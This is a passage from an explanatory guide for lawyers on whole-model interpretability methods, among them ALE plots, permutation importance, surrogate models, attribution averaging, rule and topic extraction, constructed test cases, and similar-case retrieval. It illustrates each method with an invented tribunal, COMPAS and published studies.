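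The invented model at least has a formula that applies to any combination of inputs. A model trained on real cases has learned nothing about combinations that never occur, so its predictions for them are guesses, which can be very wrong even if the model is accurate on real cases. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, trained two random forests on the same simulated data, with two strongly correlated features. Both explained 95.3% of the variation in the outcome. But across a grid of feature values that included combinations almost absent from the data, one forest had an average squared error of 336 and the other 133, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form. A court could not detect this problem from a supplier's accuracy figures, because they come from cases that do occur.

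ICE curves can expose the problem if the plot marks each real case with a dot on its own line. On the tribunal's falling line, the dots would appear only at zero and two pages, so a reader would know to disregard the rest. Goldstein and colleagues found a similar stretch without real cases in a model of white wine quality. For wines low in alcohol, the predicted rating fell as pH rose and then began to climb, but the climbing part had no dots because the data included no such wines. The model had probably carried over a pattern from stronger wines.

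### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve that mostly avoids impossible cases, and later revised the work with a co-author, Zhu. It shows accumulated local effects (ALE). Instead of moving every case to every value, the program moves each case only a short distance from where it really is:

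1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each interval, take only the cases whose real value lies in it.
3. Run the model twice on each of these cases, once with the feature at the top of the interval and once with it at the bottom, and average the differences.
4. Add up these average differences from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the cases is zero.

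Across one interval, the curve therefore changes by

the average of f(top, c) − f(bottom, c), over the cases in that interval

In the tribunal, only people without lawyers file between zero and two pages, so the curve falls by 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 there. Between six and eight pages, everyone has a lawyer, and the curve rises by 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Both changes describe real claimants. The curve's height does not, because the last step shifts the curve, so nobody should read the height as a score.

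Nothing can be learned from the plot between two and six pages, but software will draw a line there anyway. Whether the line rises or falls depends on how the software treats claimants with exactly six pages, who are on the border between two intervals. Apley puts them in the lower interval, so the interval from two to six pages contains only represented claimants, and the program draws a rise of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Borgonovo and colleagues put them in the upper interval, which leaves only the claimants with two pages, who have no lawyer, in the gap, and the program draws a fall of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Each version relies on claimants who do not exist, such as people with a lawyer and a two-page statement. Readers can avoid being misled if the plot marks where the real cases are, as Friedman's did with small ticks along the bottom.

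ALE works well in simulations when there are enough cases. Apley generated 50 datasets, each with 200 cases and two strongly correlated features, and trained a neural network on each. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be much use. But on the census data the two kinds of plot were nearly identical, so correlated features do not always spoil a partial dependence plot. Each ALE curve also took about nine seconds to compute, compared with nine minutes for a partial dependence curve. The software package *ale* (Okoli, 2025) adds confidence intervals, which should help readers notice when a bend in the curve rests on very few cases.

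ALE curves are also averages, so they can hide interactions. In the original tribunal, where lawyers and page counts are unrelated, each interval contains as many claimants whose scores rise as claimants whose scores fall by the same amount. These changes cancel out, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence plot.

Grömping makes a more serious objection, calling ALE plots "conceptually flawed" when features both interact and are correlated. The second tribunal is an example. Its curve goes down at one end and up at the other, so a reader could easily think that medium-length statements do worst, but that isn't true for any claimant. A longer statement always hurts claimants without lawyers and always helps those with them, and the curve turns only because different people are at each end. Apley considered a similar example and argued that the bend might be more revealing than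 a flat line, but that nobody should interpret either without looking at the interaction. Grömping and Apley agree that a single curve is not enough here, and disagree mainly about which incomplete curve is the better starting point.

Grömping suggests drawing a separate partial dependence curve for each group of cases, only over the range of values that occurs in that group. For the tribunal, this gives two short lines that together show all the real scores and no invented ones. For people without lawyers, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 between zero and two pages. For people with lawyers, it rises from 0.60 to 0.70 between six and eight pages.

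For a court, this is probably the best of these plots, if someone knows which groups to compare. Lawyers may be better at choosing them than statisticians, because they know which differences in treatment would be unlawful or hard to defend. They could ask for separate curves by representation, sex or disability before anyone has found an interaction.

### Why the curves suit tables better than text

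All these plots work best when a model has a modest number of features that mean something to the reader, such as facts about a defendant in a table or the factor scores in a two-stage model. In the trademark disputes described earlier, an expert could plot the predicted chance of confusion against how similar two names look, scored from 1 to 5. The five factors form only ten pairs, so the expert could also feasibly check for interactions.

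Even factor scores need some care when a program changes them one at a time. Two names with identical spelling rarely sound completely different, so changing the score for look but not the score for sound will produce some unrealistic combinations. If the model also takes the text as input, as that trademark model does, the altered score may contradict the text.

Partial dependence plots are much less suitable for raw text, because nobody will read a curve for each of thousands of words and phrases. Importance scores could help choose a few, but most words are missing from most documents, so much of each curve would be based on only a few cases.

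Changing one word's value can also create a document that nobody could write. In "Police beat the applicant", each word makes up a quarter of the sentence. If a program doubles the share of "beat" to a half and leaves the others alone, the shares add up to 125%. A program could also set "code criminal procedure" to three occurrences and "code criminal" to none, although every occurrence of the longer phrase contains the shorter one.

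A curve for a single word can still make sense. Naylor and colleagues plotted the effect of "intub", a fragment of "intubated", in an interpretable model that predicts from hospital notes whether a patient will die. Intubation is a medical event, so a doctor can judge whether the curve is reasonable. Few words in a judgment correspond so clearly to one fact. A curve for "failed", for example, would average over failures by the authorities and by the applicant.

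Transformers have no column of word counts to change, and a curve for one position in an embedding would mean nothing to a lawyer. A better way to learn how a transformer responds to a fact is to rewrite the sentence that mentions the fact and run the model again.

### Why a curve is not a causal claim

Like other explanations of a model, partial dependence plots show how the output changes when someone changes an input, not how a case would have turned out if the underlying fact had been different.

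In the tribunal model, a lawyer who pads a client's statement from six pages to eight raises the score from 0.60 to 0.70. The claim is no stronger than before. Perhaps long statements from represented claimants tended to succeed in the past because those claimants had more evidence to describe. The model would then have learned a real pattern, and the curve would reproduce it faithfully, but the evidence won those cases and extra pages would not. (If the tribunal relies on the score, padding might still work, which is a good reason for the tribunal to stop relying on it.)

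The depression trial gives somewhat more support to a causal reading. Researchers assigned the treatments, so changing that input represents a choice they could have made for the same patient. Nobody assigns lawyers to claimants in this way, so the tribunal's curves lack this support for a causal reading.

A pattern in a plot may also be an accident of training. Goldstein and colleagues suggest a test for apparent interactions. The researcher creates 19 plots from artificial data that contain no interaction and hides the real plot among them. A viewer who has not seen the real plot then tries to pick it out, with a one in 20 chance of doing so by luck. The plot from the depression trial was easy to spot, but the wine plot was much harder, so the evidence for its interaction was weaker.

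An expert witness who relies on crossing lines should be able to report a result like this. It would support a claim that representation and length were in fact associated with success in the way the model predicts, but not advice to a client to write more or a finding that anyone lost because they wrote too much.

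## Importance scores, surrogate models and rules for a whole model

The tribunal's partial dependence plot for statement length would be just as flat if the model didn't use page counts. An auditor can test whether the model uses them by shuffling the page counts and checking whether its output changes.

### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance is the amount by which a model's predictions get worse when a program shuffles one feature among the cases. The program needs cases with known outcomes, and follows these steps:

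1. Run the model and record how often it is wrong.
2. Shuffle one feature, so that each case receives the value of another case chosen at random, and leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model again and record how often it is wrong now.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the results, and move on to the next feature.

Shuffling keeps the same set of values but breaks their connection with the outcomes. If a tool gets 20 of 100 claims wrong before the shuffle and 35 afterwards, the feature was worth 15 percentage points of accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead:

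model reliance = average error with the feature shuffled / average error without shuffling

Here the ratio is 35/20 = 1.75. A value of 1 means that the feature does not reduce the model's errors, and a value of 2 means that the errors double without the feature.

The invented tribunal has no recorded outcomes, but an auditor can still measure how far shuffling a feature moves the scores. The statements of two random claimants differ by 3.2 pages on average, and each page changes the score by 0.05, so shuffling length moves the score by 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16 on average. Shuffling representation moves it by 0.12. Both features clearly matter, even though their curves were flat.

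Importance picks up the effect that the curve missed because it measures how much the model's score changes, regardless of direction. It therefore can't show whether long statements help or harm claimants. A value of 0.16 would also fit a model in which they help everyone or harm everyone. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a treatment with an average effect of zero can still be important for predicting results if it helps some patients more than others. An auditor who finds a high importance score for page counts still needs separate curves for claimants with and without lawyers.

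### Shuffling when features are related

Like partial dependence plots, shuffling can create claimants who do not exist. In the second version of the tribunal, people with lawyers file six or eight pages and the others file none or two. Shuffling length moves the score by 0.175 on average, but that average includes many impossible claimants, such as one with a lawyer and no pages.

Fisher and colleagues describe an alternative that shuffles a feature only among cases that match on the other features. This swaps page counts of six and eight among claimants with lawyers, and zero and two among those without, and changes the score by only 0.05 on average. Both figures are correct. The larger one measures how strongly page counts affect the formula's score in general, and the smaller one measures what they add when the model already includes whether the claimant has a lawyer.

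The restricted version of the shuffle is a bad way to look for discrimination. Suppose a model gives a large weight to ethnicity, and everyone in a given postcode has the same ethnicity. Shuffling ethnicity among people with the same postcode changes nothing, so its importance is zero. A supplier could truthfully report that figure, so a defence lawyer should ask which version of the shuffle produced it. The restricted version is also hard to calculate for a tool like COMPAS, because hardly any two defendants will match on 130 pieces of information. Statisticians then have to rely on extra assumptions about how the features are related.

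### One model or every good model

Shuffling a feature's values measures how much a finished model relies on that feature, whereas retraining without it tests whether another model could perform well without it. When Watson and colleagues retrained their employment classifier without the giveaway phrases, it did almost as well, but the original classifier may still have relied on them heavily. A claimant needs to know what the model that scored them relied on, while a court choosing software may care more about whether a model without the objectionable feature would be good enough.

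Fisher and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. They applied this method to COMPAS by studying flexible models that predict COMPAS scores from the criminal records of Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models that predict the scores well relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without access to COMPAS. Even a feature that is far from dominant can change some people's scores.

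Equally good models can rely on very different features. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) reports that features related to prior offences were very important in some of the near-best trees for the COMPAS data. An expert who has examined only one tree therefore cannot present its importance scores as facts about reoffending. Checking more models may be manageable. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) examines 2,003 rule sets for the same kind of data and reports that estimates from a sample were close to those from the whole collection.

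For raw text, shuffling one word at a time is rarely useful, because a classifier that uses thousands of words performs almost as well without "prison" if "detainee" remains. Shuffling a group of related words together works better, as does shuffling a legal factor in a two-stage model.

### Surrogate models and fidelity

The imitations of COMPAS are similar to surrogate models, which are simple models trained to imitate the predictions of a complex one. To build a surrogate, a developer runs the complex model on many cases and trains a simple model, such as a small decision tree, on the complex model's predictions rather than the real outcomes. People then read the tree instead of the complex model.

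Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model, which is different from how often either of them is right. For classes such as "win" and "loss", it is usually the share of cases on which the two agree. For scores, a common measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between surrogate and model) / (sum of squared gaps between the model's scores and their average)

An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and an R² of 0 is no better than giving everyone the average score.

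In the first version of the tribunal, a tree with one split has an R² of 0. If it splits on representation, both groups average 0.50. If it splits on length, so do both of those groups, wherever the split is. A tree that splits on representation and then on length does much better:

| Claimant | Model's scores | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, 0 or 2 pages | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Lawyer, 4, 6 or 8 pages | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.60 |
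| No lawyer, 0 or 2 pages | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.65 |
| No lawyer, 4, 6 or 8 pages | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40 |

With one claimant of each length, the squared gaps in each half of the table add up to 0.025, compared with 0.10 for the average score. R² is therefore 1 − 0.025/0.10 = 0.75.

The zero is useful because it shows that the first tree has failed, whereas a flat curve gives no sign of failure. But many programs build a tree one split at a time and stop when the next split brings no improvement. These programs would never reach the second tree, because the first split brings no improvement. A developer who gets a fidelity of zero should try a deeper tree before concluding that the model has no pattern to find.

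### What a court may conclude from an imperfect surrogate

The second tree correctly shows the broad pattern that longer statements help people with lawyers and hurt people without them. An auditor who learned this would have good reason to demand an explanation from the tribunal.

The tree is less reliable about individuals. Suppose again that the tribunal treats any score above 0.5 as a likely win. The tree and the model then agree about 90% of claimants. The other 10% all have a lawyer and a four-page statement, and the tree predicts a win for all of them, while the model predicts a win for none. An overall fidelity figure doesn't show which claimants the two disagree about, so a court should ask for the figure within each legally relevant group.

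Fidelity should also be compared with how often the model gives its most common answer. As with accuracy, a surrogate that always gives that answer can have high fidelity and explain nothing. The F1 score helps detect this when it is calculated with the model's predictions in place of the true outcomes.

Surrogate models do not reproduce COMPAS scores well. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) used flexible models to predict the scores, and their typical error was about 2.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10, enough to move a defendant from medium risk to high risk. The public records probably lack much of the information COMPAS uses. An expert could not responsibly use such a model to tell a court why a particular defendant received an 8.

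A surrogate is therefore a reasonable basis for further questions, but not for a finding about how the model treated one person. Anyone who can obtain enough outputs to train a surrogate can probably also run the real model on the person's case, change the fact in dispute and run it again, which is usually a better way to get that finding. In the EU, a surrogate on its own seems unlikely to satisfy the right that CK won to learn the procedure "actually applied" to her data, because it describes a different program's procedure.

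### Averaging explanations of single cases

Another approach combines explanations of individual predictions. Many methods that explain a single prediction give each feature an attribution, a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Averaging a feature's attributions over many cases gives that feature's score for the whole model.

SHAP, a widely used method, would give length an attribution of +0.10 for a tribunal claimant with eight pages and a lawyer, and −0.10 for one with eight pages and no lawyer. The average over all claimants is zero, so the effect disappears, as it did in the flat curve. If the program drops the minus signs before averaging, length and representation each get 0.06. The reader then knows that both features matter but not in which direction. Plotting each claimant's attributions before averaging would show the two opposite groups.

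A program can instead pick a few cases that together cover the features that matter most often, and show their explanations in full. Lawyers may find this natural, since they are used to reading sample files. For the tribunal, four claimants would be enough, two from each group, one with a long statement and one with a short one. But if all the selected claimants had lawyers, the reader would conclude that long statements help everyone. A program that selects for common patterns will also tend to leave out small groups, even though the complaint may come from one of them.

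### Merging explanations into rules

GloVE, a method from IBM researchers, merges single-case explanations into rules. It is designed for language models used as "judges", meaning that they grade or sort text, not that they decide legal disputes. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested it on Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, which screen text for harmful content.

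One of their examples is the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a screening model wrongly labelled harmful. GloVE explains it in three steps:

1. A second language model proposes ideas that support each possible label, such as "cutting off heads" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME, a single-case method, finds the words that influenced the decision, here "cut off" on one side and "fish" and "cooking" on the other.
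3. Another language model discards any idea that those words do not support.

This leaves a rule such as "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context". After collecting rules from many texts, GloVE groups similar ideas, suggests a common label for each group, and uses a fact-checking program to choose the label that follows from the most ideas in the group. It repeats these steps until the list is short.

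On seven datasets, GloVE's final rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of texts, while a decision tree based on individual words agreed on only 22% to 71%. The tree agreed with Llama Guard at least as often as GloVE did on six of the seven datasets. But on three of those six, the tree's F1 score was 0.28 or lower, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for GloVE, which suggests that the tree mostly gave the more common answer.

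The "because" and "despite" format would suit legal decisions, where most cases have arguments on each side. But Gajcin and colleagues did not test GloVE on any legal decisions. In the checking step, a language model confirms that the influential words support an idea, but nobody removes the idea from the text to see whether the decision changes. An idea could therefore pass the check because it summarizes the words sensibly, even if the screening model never used it.

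People did not learn much from the rules either. Eighteen IBM employees each saw one of the two kinds of explanation, then predicted how the screening model would label ten texts. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those who saw the word-based tree were right 58% of the time. Random guessing between the two labels would be right about 50% of the time.

### Topics as combinations of facts

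A ranked list of features cannot show that a model reaches the same result by different routes. A bank's model might refuse one applicant for low income and high debt, and another for an unstable work history. In *ProToMEx*, Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026) try to separate such routes using topics, like those Aletras and colleagues found in the text of human rights cases.

ProToMEx works on tables, so it first turns each row into an artificial document whose "words" are feature values, such as an income within a certain range, and the model's prediction. Values more typical of the predicted class appear more often. A standard topic program then finds values that tend to occur together, and the topics that contain a prediction serve as the whole-model explanation for it. In the tribunal, it would ideally find two topics for "likely win", one combining a lawyer with a long statement and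 the other combining no lawyer with a short one, which would summarize the model better than any single importance score could.

The researchers tested ProToMEx on artificial data and on data about loans, lung cancer, wine and air quality, but not on legal decisions or ordinary text. On the artificial data, where they knew the true patterns, the topics' average similarity to those patterns was between 0.62 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Once trained, ProToMEx explained a case from the loan data in about a thousandth of a second, while SHAP took 13 seconds.

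ProToMEx's accuracy on the real data is harder to judge because nobody knows the right explanations. Georgara and colleagues therefore counted how many of the features that SHAP scored as influential were missing from the topics. They report that ProToMEx missed fewer than three in most cases on every dataset, but their own figures for lung cancer show that it missed three or more in about 49 of 60 cases. SHAP may also be wrong, so the comparison shows only how closely two approximations agree. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the topics.

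### A few features that settle most predictions

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set of features that largely determines what a model will predict. They measure a set by the chance that two random cases get the same prediction if they have the same values for every feature in the set. For the tribunal, again with a cut-off of 0.5, the chances are:

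| What the two claimants have in common | Chance of the same prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 52% |
| Representation | 52% |
| Statement length | 60% |
| Both | 100% |

Together the two features determine every prediction, though neither is much use alone. A program that adds one feature at a time can miss such sets, for the same reason that some programs never find the second surrogate tree. The researchers built artificial examples in which one decoy feature helped a little by itself, while the important features helped only in combination. The one-at-a-time method usually chose the decoy and stopped. The researchers' own method, which uses Fourier analysis to detect combinations, found the right set in all 40 runs.

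Their nine real datasets included COMPAS data, the closest any of these three recent methods came to a legal decision. They trained a neural network on the data and explained that network, not COMPAS itself. The best three yes/no features were whether a defendant is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Two defendants with the same three answers would get the same prediction about 86% of the time.

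The method assumes that features are independent of each other, so its random defendants include some who are both over 31 and under 25. The 86% is therefore partly an average over people who cannot exist, and it could be higher or lower for real defendants. The list of three questions also doesn't show which answers lead the network to predict reoffending. The network was only 62% accurate, so even a perfect explanation of it would be a poor guide to who reoffends.

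### Testing a model with constructed cases

All these tools describe what a model does, but the reader still has to judge whether the model is right. If the law is clear on a point, a lawyer can test the model directly by writing cases in which only that point matters and checking its answers.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, trained neural networks on decisions about a fictional welfare benefit that pays pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions. One is being of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men. Another is living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient. The researchers generated thousands of applicants with the correct decisions, and described each applicant by 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant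 ones.

They then built a separate test set for each of these two conditions. Every applicant in a set met the other five conditions, so a network could do well only if it had learned the remaining one. The table gives the average accuracy of their simplest networks over 50 runs.

| Training cases | Conditions failed by ineligible applicants in training | Ordinary test | Age and gender test | Patient and distance test |
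|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | One or more | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 | One or more | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 | Exactly one | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 | Exactly one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

In the first row, a network that was right 99% of the time had learned almost nothing about two of the six conditions. Ineligible applicants usually failed about four conditions at once, so checking only four of the six is enough to get 98.95% of ordinary cases right. But applicants who fail only one condition need careful attention, and when the same networks were tested on a mix of these applicants and eligible ones, accuracy fell to 72%.

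Better-chosen training data helped much more than extra data, which helped a little, as the last two rows show. When a targeted test shows that a model has not learned a condition, developers can therefore add training cases whose outcome depends on that condition.

Steging and colleagues also tested networks on real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage caused by a wrongful act. They reduced the rules to ten yes/no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about 35% of the possible cases, were 97% to 98% accurate on the full set. One rule is that the act must be imputable to the person, for instance because they were at fault. In test cases where it was not imputable, the networks with three hidden layers had an average output of 0.875 when the correct output was 0, so they usually predicted liability where there was none. The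 networks' accuracy on the whole imputability test was still about 91%, but always answering "liable" would score 87.5%.

### Would importance scores have found the gap?

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP to the welfare networks and averaged the attributions over 500 cases. For networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, the averages revealed a problem. Gender and patient type were missing from the 20 most important features, and distance looked no more important than the irrelevant features.

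For networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, the averages were misleading. Patient type and distance now ranked high, as they should, and almost everything else looked right, so a lawyer would have approved the list. But the networks were still only 64% accurate on the patient and distance test, because they used the right features incorrectly. The researchers also read 120 LIME explanations across their experiments, and these did not contradict the SHAP results.

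This is probably the most useful finding here for anyone who has to approve a legal AI system. Suppliers tend to show a list of sensible features, but a model with such a list can still misapply the law. In the distance rule, as in the tribunal's formula, the effect of one feature reverses depending on another, and importance scores cannot show whether the model has learned the reversal correctly.

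### Constructed cases for text

Artificial rules are easier to test than real disputes because the researcher knows every correct answer. In real cases, lawyers may disagree about what should happen when one fact changes, and someone has to write each altered text. This is why the 500 altered cases used to check the sentencing model in *JPO* needed legal collaborators.

Templates can reduce the work of writing tests. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, generated puzzles about witnesses. In one, Alice says the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. If we should believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying, we should not believe Alice, because nobody has challenged Bob. A program can lengthen the puzzle, swap in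 any of 474 names and 90 statements, and still work out the correct answer. New puzzles also prevent a model from succeeding by remembering a published test.

GPT-4o got this puzzle wrong, then got it right when the researchers put the same statements in a different order. Changing the names and the opening statement could also change whether a model answered correctly. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. The check is still worth running, because neither the order of the paragraphs in a statement of facts nor the name of a witness should change a legal conclusion on its own.

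A constructed case can also test for something the law forbids. Running the model twice, on eight-page cases that differ only in whether the claimant is represented, would reveal the tribunal's problem without any access to the formula. But the tester has to think of representation first, and someone who tested only for sex and disability would find nothing wrong. Even a failed test shows that the model breaks a rule but not what it does instead.

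### Comparing the whole-model tools

Because the tools fail in different ways, an auditor can use one to check another. For instance, if page counts have a high importance score, the auditor has good reason to draw separate curves, and to construct test cases if a curve looks suspicious.

| Tool | Question it helps answer | Output | Fit to raw text | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | Which words raise or lower the score? | One weight per word or phrase | Good, but only for linear classifiers | The list is too long to read, and related words share their weight unpredictably |
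| Partial dependence plot | How does the average prediction change with one feature? | A curve | Poor | Opposite effects cancel out, and some of the averaged cases may be impossible |
| Permutation importance | How much does the model rely on this feature? | One number per feature | Poor for single words, better for groups of words or legal factors | It gives no direction, and related features distort it |
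| Surrogate model | Can a simple model reproduce most of the predictions? | A small tree or rule list, with a fidelity score | Fair, if the words or factors are readable | Its errors may all fall on one group of people |
| Averaged attributions | Which features push predictions the most? | A ranked list | Fair, though a word's effect can vary with its context | The right features can hide a wrong rule |
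| Representative cases | What do typical explanations look like? | A few explained cases | Good | Small groups may be left out |
| Merged rules (GloVE) | Which ideas count for and against a result? | "Because" and "despite" rules | Good in design, but untested on legal decisions | The rules may be plausible without being faithful |
| Topics (ProToMEx) | Which combinations of facts go with a result? | Groups of feature values | Untested, because it works on tables | It can miss features that other methods rank as influential |
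| Global probabilistic explanation | Which few features settle most predictions? | A short list of features | Poor, because it becomes slow with many features | It assumes that features are independent, and it gives no direction |
| Constructed cases | Does the model follow this particular rule? | A score for each rule tested | Good, if someone can write realistic texts | It covers only the rules that the tester thought of |

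## Similar earlier cases as an explanation

Lawyers argue from earlier cases and rarely from importance scores or curves, so some researchers explain a model's prediction by showing similar past cases. For instance, a dismissed worker might learn that the model predicts their claim will fail because four similar claimants lost.

Using similar earlier cases as an explanation suits common law systems such as those of England and the United States, where a court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference between the cases. This duty can hold even if the later court thinks the earlier decision was wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. Similar cases also matter in Czech law, which is not based on precedent. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025)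 reports that searching for similar decisions makes up a large part of the work of judges, clerks and analysts at the Czech Constitutional Court.

### Three meanings of "similar"

No two cases are identical, so lawyers ask whether they are the same in the respects that matter legally. The answer can be unclear even for a famous precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, but that decision might cover only drinks, or everything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A later court has to read the reasoning to determine which of these it covers.

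Textual similarity is cruder and measures how much wording two documents share. Similarity inside the model measures how close two cases are in the numbers the model uses to make its prediction. The two tribunal claimants with the same score of 0.30, one dismissed for having a disability and the other for stealing, are identical inside the model. But a lawyer would see little in common between their claims, and their statements might share few words.

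Similar earlier cases can help justify a decision if the similarity is legally relevant, and can help explain what the model did if the cases are similar inside the model. A supplier could easily blur this distinction by attaching a separate search program to a classifier and displaying the search results as "similar cases". A lawyer might find those cases useful but would learn nothing from them about the classifier.

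### Cosine similarity

Programs usually compare documents by cosine similarity, which measures how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

For word counts, the result runs from 0, when the documents share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

The sentences "Landlord did serve valid notice" and "Landlord did not serve valid notice" contradict each other, but their similarity is about 0.91. They share five words, each used once, so the numerator is 5. The first sentence has five words and the second has six, so the denominator is √5 × √6 ≈ 5.48, and 5/5.48 ≈ 0.91. "Owner gave proper written warning" shares no words with the first sentence, so their similarity is 0, though a lawyer might treat the two alike.

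TF-IDF would make the first problem worse. Almost every judgment contains "not", so the word would get a low multiplier and the two contradictory sentences would look even more alike.

Real case law has the same problem. For about 67% of the queries analysed in *LegalPincite* (2026), a dataset for searching EU case law, some irrelevant paragraph matched the query's wording more closely than the relevant one did.

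### How far embeddings help

Embeddings partly solve the problem of different wording. A model learns them from the contexts in which words occur, so "landlord" and "owner" get similar numbers. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that the embeddings of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have high cosine similarity. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) found that the language model Gemma 2 places "obvious" and "nonobvious" close together, though whether an invention can be patented can depend on which one applies.

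*Legal Case Document Similarity* (Bhattacharya, Pal and colleagues, 2022) compared such methods' scores with those of two legal academics, who rated the similarity of 90 pairs of Indian Supreme Court cases from 0 to 1. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the average of the two academics' ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Method | Correlation with the lawyers' ratings |
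|---|---|
| BERT | 0.20 |
| BERT-PLI (trained for finding earlier cases) | 0.28 |
| LegalBERT (trained on legal text) | 0.30 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 |
| Shared and related citations | 0.65 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.70 |
| Doc2Vec and citations combined | about 0.78 |

The two lawyers' ratings had a correlation of 0.77, so the best method did about as well as could be expected. The researchers trained Doc2Vec, an older method that learns an embedding for a whole document, on 53,068 of the same court's cases. They used the four transformers without further training, feeding them a few sentences at a time and averaging the results. The transformers overestimated the similarity of almost every pair.

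The lawyers gave their highest ratings to pairs of cases with similar facts, reasoning and results, and lower ratings when the facts matched but the results differed. A program that looks for cases similar to a pending claim cannot compare results, because the claim has not been decided.

Newer embeddings are better at finding earlier cases. *LLM-based Embedders for Prior Case Retrieval* (Premasiri, Ranasinghe and Mitkov, 2025) compared embeddings from large language models, which can take in most judgments whole, with BM25, a standard word-matching method related to TF-IDF. It scored them by mean average precision, which is 1 if every relevant case ranks above all the others. On one set of Indian cases, the best embeddings scored 0.47 and BM25 scored 0.16. The gains were smaller on Canadian cases (0.32 against 0.26), a second Indian set (0.27 against 0.20) and Chinese cases (0.14 against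 0.12). Tests like these mostly treat a case as relevant if the judgment cited it, so they do not show that the embeddings would match lawyers' ratings.

Embeddings don't always beat plain word matching, either. In *BenGER* (2026), people graded 45 answers to German legal problems. The grades had a correlation of only 0.32 with the answers' embedding similarity to a model solution, but about 0.70 with measures of shared wording. (These were grades for quality, which is a different thing from similarity between cases.)

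The score also depends on how the embeddings were trained. *GLARE* (2024), which matches Brazilian appeals to legal themes, repeats other researchers' warning that cosine similarity between learned embeddings can be arbitrary, because different training can produce different similarities from the same data. Two suppliers could therefore give a claimant different lists of "similar cases" without either making a mistake.

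Even a good score doesn't show in what way two cases are alike. *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval Using Lexical, Semantic, and Rhetorical Role* (2026) compared 5,184 pairs of Indian cases that were officially relevant to each other with 5,181 pairs that only looked similar. It concluded that matching facts do not necessarily make a case relevant. Comparisons involving the reasons for the court's decision separated the two groups better than comparisons of the statutes.

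Shared citations are easier to inspect. One pair of cases in the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues cited the same rarely used section of an Indian anti-smuggling law, and the lawyers rated their similarity at 0.87. Another pair shared the section on punishment for murder, which murder cases of every kind cite. The lawyers rated that pair at 0.03, but an early version of the citation method gave it 0.49. A lawyer who saw the shared section, and not just the score, could have dismissed the match immediately.

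### Which past cases changed the prediction?

Influence methods estimate how a prediction would change if a particular case had been missing from the training data, so they don't require a definition of what makes two cases similar.

Suppose a simple model predicts a claimant's chance of success from ten past claimants with the same features, three of whom won. It predicts 3/10 = 0.30. Without one of the winners, it would predict 2/9 ≈ 0.22, so each winner raised the prediction by about 0.08. Without one of the losers, it would predict 3/9 ≈ 0.33, so each loser lowered it by about 0.03. Each winner therefore had more influence than each loser, even though all ten cases are equally similar to the new one.

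A neural network would need retraining after each removal, which takes too long with thousands of cases. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, by calculating what would happen if one training case counted for slightly more:

influence of old case z on new case z′ = −g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) lists how the error on case z changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the error over all the training cases. A negative result means that giving z more weight in training would reduce the error on z′. The estimate is accurate only for very small changes in how much a case counts, and removing a case altogether is a larger change.

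### Do models use precedent as judges do?

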